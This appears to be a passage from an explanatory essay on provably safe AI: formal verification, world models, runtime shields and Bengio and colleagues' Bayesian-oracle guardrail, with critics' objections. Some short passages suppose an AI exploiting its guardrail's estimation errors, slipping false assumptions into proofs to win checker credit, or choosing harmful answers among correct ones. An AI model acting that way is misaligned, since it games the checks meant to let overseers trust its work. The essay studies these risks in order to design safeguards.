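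A proof that covers every starting state does not have to predict what a person will do, so it does not need the data such a prediction would require, as Omohundro's example of the weight on a spring shows. The cart needs the rough position of everyone nearby, but no information about their brains.

### AI help that comes too late, and the wrong machine

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on AI to do most of the verification work. Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but he thinks the main difficulty is writing models and specifications. Experts have spent millions of hours on physics and biology without producing the models these proposals need, and he doubts that adding AGI workers at the level of human experts would be enough. If the approach requires AI far beyond human ability, it will come too late to prevent the danger it is meant to address.

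Omohundro called this the biggest challenge, and described a race between AI for safety and AI for unsafe capabilities. The co-author was more hopeful in a reply to critics, and suggested that safe AI systems could help experts write models, much as they already help programmers, and could search for surprising cases that a draft specification allows. Experts would still read and approve the result. As evidence of progress, the co-author cited AI systems' improvement from solving 26% to 63% of the problems in a formal mathematics test within a year. Those problems were already stated formally, however, so the figures concern the part of the work where Dickson already expected AI to help.

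Dickson's last objection is that nobody can tell whether the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. It may have a manufacturing fault or a hidden back door, and an inspector might have to take it apart to find out. A user of a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect anything. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical machines will need intensive and continuous inspections.

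Proponents reply that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system, and that hardware can detect tampering and erase its secret keys. These measures can show that a robot is running the approved program, but not that its brake pads are still thick enough, so Dickson is right about the inspections. But airlines regularly inspect their aircraft and still fly them, so this objection is mostly about cost. The cart might need only a monthly brake test.

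### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, criticises the proposals in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers overstate what it can do.

He argues first that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can handle, and that proofs that ignore rounding are irrelevant to real computers. The reply to critics largely agrees, and explains that the plan is to verify the actions an AI proposes rather than the AI itself. A shield likewise checks the actions of a learned controller without verifying the controller.

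His next argument also applies to the shield. Someone who proves a system safe relative to a world model has "just moved it around a bit", he says, because they still have to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent their time asking directly what could go wrong. But people who try to write a proof have to ask that question too. They can still miss a danger, such as the finger in the hospital door.

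Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people can avoid the risks of general AI by using it only to write verified tools. If a tool can identify the best action, somebody will repeatedly request that action as robot commands in an automated loop, and the tool will then control the robot. A verified shield between the commands and the motors would still make the robot stop in time, but the robot might do harm in ways that the shield's specification doesn't cover.

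In a comment on the reply, he accused advocates of talking about narrow, well-understood tasks when they want to show that guarantees are feasible, and about powerful general AI when they want to show that guarantees are necessary. This criticism is fair. The reply itself describes the approach as best suited to fields with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, as a household robot's work does. He also thinks that a runtime monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, but this is mistaken, because these guarantees depend on assumptions that can fail during operation.

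A robot can still have a useful guarantee if the proof assumes only a simple limit on human behavior, such as a top speed. Such limits are harder to find for other kinds of harm. A robot that must never frighten or manipulate the person it cares for would need a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and a commenter asked what that would look like.

Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, funds some of the groundwork through its Safeguarded AI programme, including a modelling language that can combine probabilities with quantities that the model does not predict. The shield from Munich already has the three components in a narrow robotic setting, with measurements on a real arm. It shows that the architecture can work for contact between an arm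 and a person in a room with motion tracking, which is a much narrower result than a general guarantee against harm.

### A committee of theories

Writing a world model by hand may be impossible for an open-ended task. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues study what a system could guarantee if it learned its model from data without assuming that any one model is right.

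One proposal works like a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Before the robot acts, every member estimates the probability of harm. A majority vote is unsafe, because the member who is right may be in the minority. But if the robot uses the highest estimate, it can't underestimate the true probability.

With many theories on the committee, at least one will always predict disaster, so the robot needs a way to ignore the least plausible ones. Bayesian statistics gives each theory a prior probability and updates it to a posterior probability as data come in. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability and choose a number α between 0 and 1. A theory stays on the committee if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

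Here is an invented example with three theories about a corridor floor, which all had the same prior probability of one third:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry. | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| The floor is damp. | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| The floor is icy. | 0.02 | 0.3 |

With α = 0.05, the icy theory drops out because its posterior is below 0.05, and the highest remaining risk estimate is 0.01. With α = 0.01, the theory stays and the highest estimate is 0.3. A robot allowed to accept a risk of up to 0.02 would drive on in the first case and slow down in the second.

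The guarantee holds because the posterior of the true theory is unlikely to fall very far, even if the data happen to be misleading. For any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its prior. So if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with that probability the true theory always stays on the committee, and the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm. In the example, this gives a confidence of at least 85% for α = 0.05 and 97% for α = 0.01. The theorem doesn't require observations to be independent, which suits a robot whose actions affect what it sees next.

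Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. An agent tries to collect high rewards, but the machine explodes if a single reward is too high. Over 10,000 games, a very small α made the guardrail reject nearly every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α near 1, it often died. With a large α, the guardrail's risk estimates were high enough for most actions overall, but they were usually too low for dangerous actions with a true risk of 50%.

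The theorem also assumes that the system's initial set of theories includes the true one, with a prior above zero, so the problem of the incomplete model remains. If no theory includes the gap beside the hinges of the hospital door, all of them may predict that shutting the door on a finger is safe, and more data won't add the missing theory. In some cases, the system would settle on the theories that come closest to predicting its observations, but those may be badly wrong about a rare injury it has never observed.

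The data must also contain information about harm. Suppose a robot records an injury whenever its contact sensor registers a high force. One theory predicts injuries and another predicts high readings. As long as injuries and high readings always coincide, no observation can distinguish the two theories. A small α makes it likely that both theories stay on the committee, so the robot can avoid actions that would separate injuries from high readings, such as covering its sensor.

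Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the posterior probabilities exactly for realistic sets of theories, and that a neural network that estimates them will make mistakes, which the agent might learn to exploit. They also don't know how to stop the method from being far too cautious.

### What cheap proofs change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro reported that an AI program had proved 82.6% of the theorems in one formal library, but they conceded that no AI could yet verify large programs by itself. AI systems now produce large amounts of formal mathematics.

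This should make a large difference to software. If proofs take little work, developers can extend them to the unverified code where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs. They can also repeat a proof after every update, which removes one of the main practical objections to verifying robots whose programs keep changing.

If proofs took little work to produce, a developer could also have an AI weaken each assumption in turn until the proof fails. For the cart, this would produce a table showing, for each gap, the highest walking speed and the weakest brakes for which the proof still holds. Engineers would then know which measurements matter most and how far off each one can be before the proof fails.

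But even if the time needed for a proof falls from a year to an hour, somebody still has to record how fast people move on a ward and test how a brake performs after six months of use, which takes as long as before. In the formula for the total probability of harm, faster proofs therefore do little to reduce the chance that an assumption is false.

An AI that gets credit for every proof the checker accepts may add a convenient assumption, such as that nobody enters the corridor at night. The checker would accept the proof even if the assumption were false. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI, and the same should apply to the assumptions. Reading them could become the slowest part of the work, especially if the AI produces hundreds of pages.

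An untrusted AI can also cause harm through its choice among correct answers. If a hundred programs meet the specification, it could pick the one that does the most harm in ways the specification doesn't cover. The co-author who replied to the critics suggests asking for a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the AI could choose only whether to answer. This may work for some mathematical problems, but a robot crossing a room usually has many safe paths, so the designers would have to add rules until only one is left or accept that the AI has some freedom.

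In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro wrote that he would like a precise measure of how likely each assumption is to fail, particularly when an adversary is trying to break it. He doesn't think the philosophical groundwork for such a measure exists yet.
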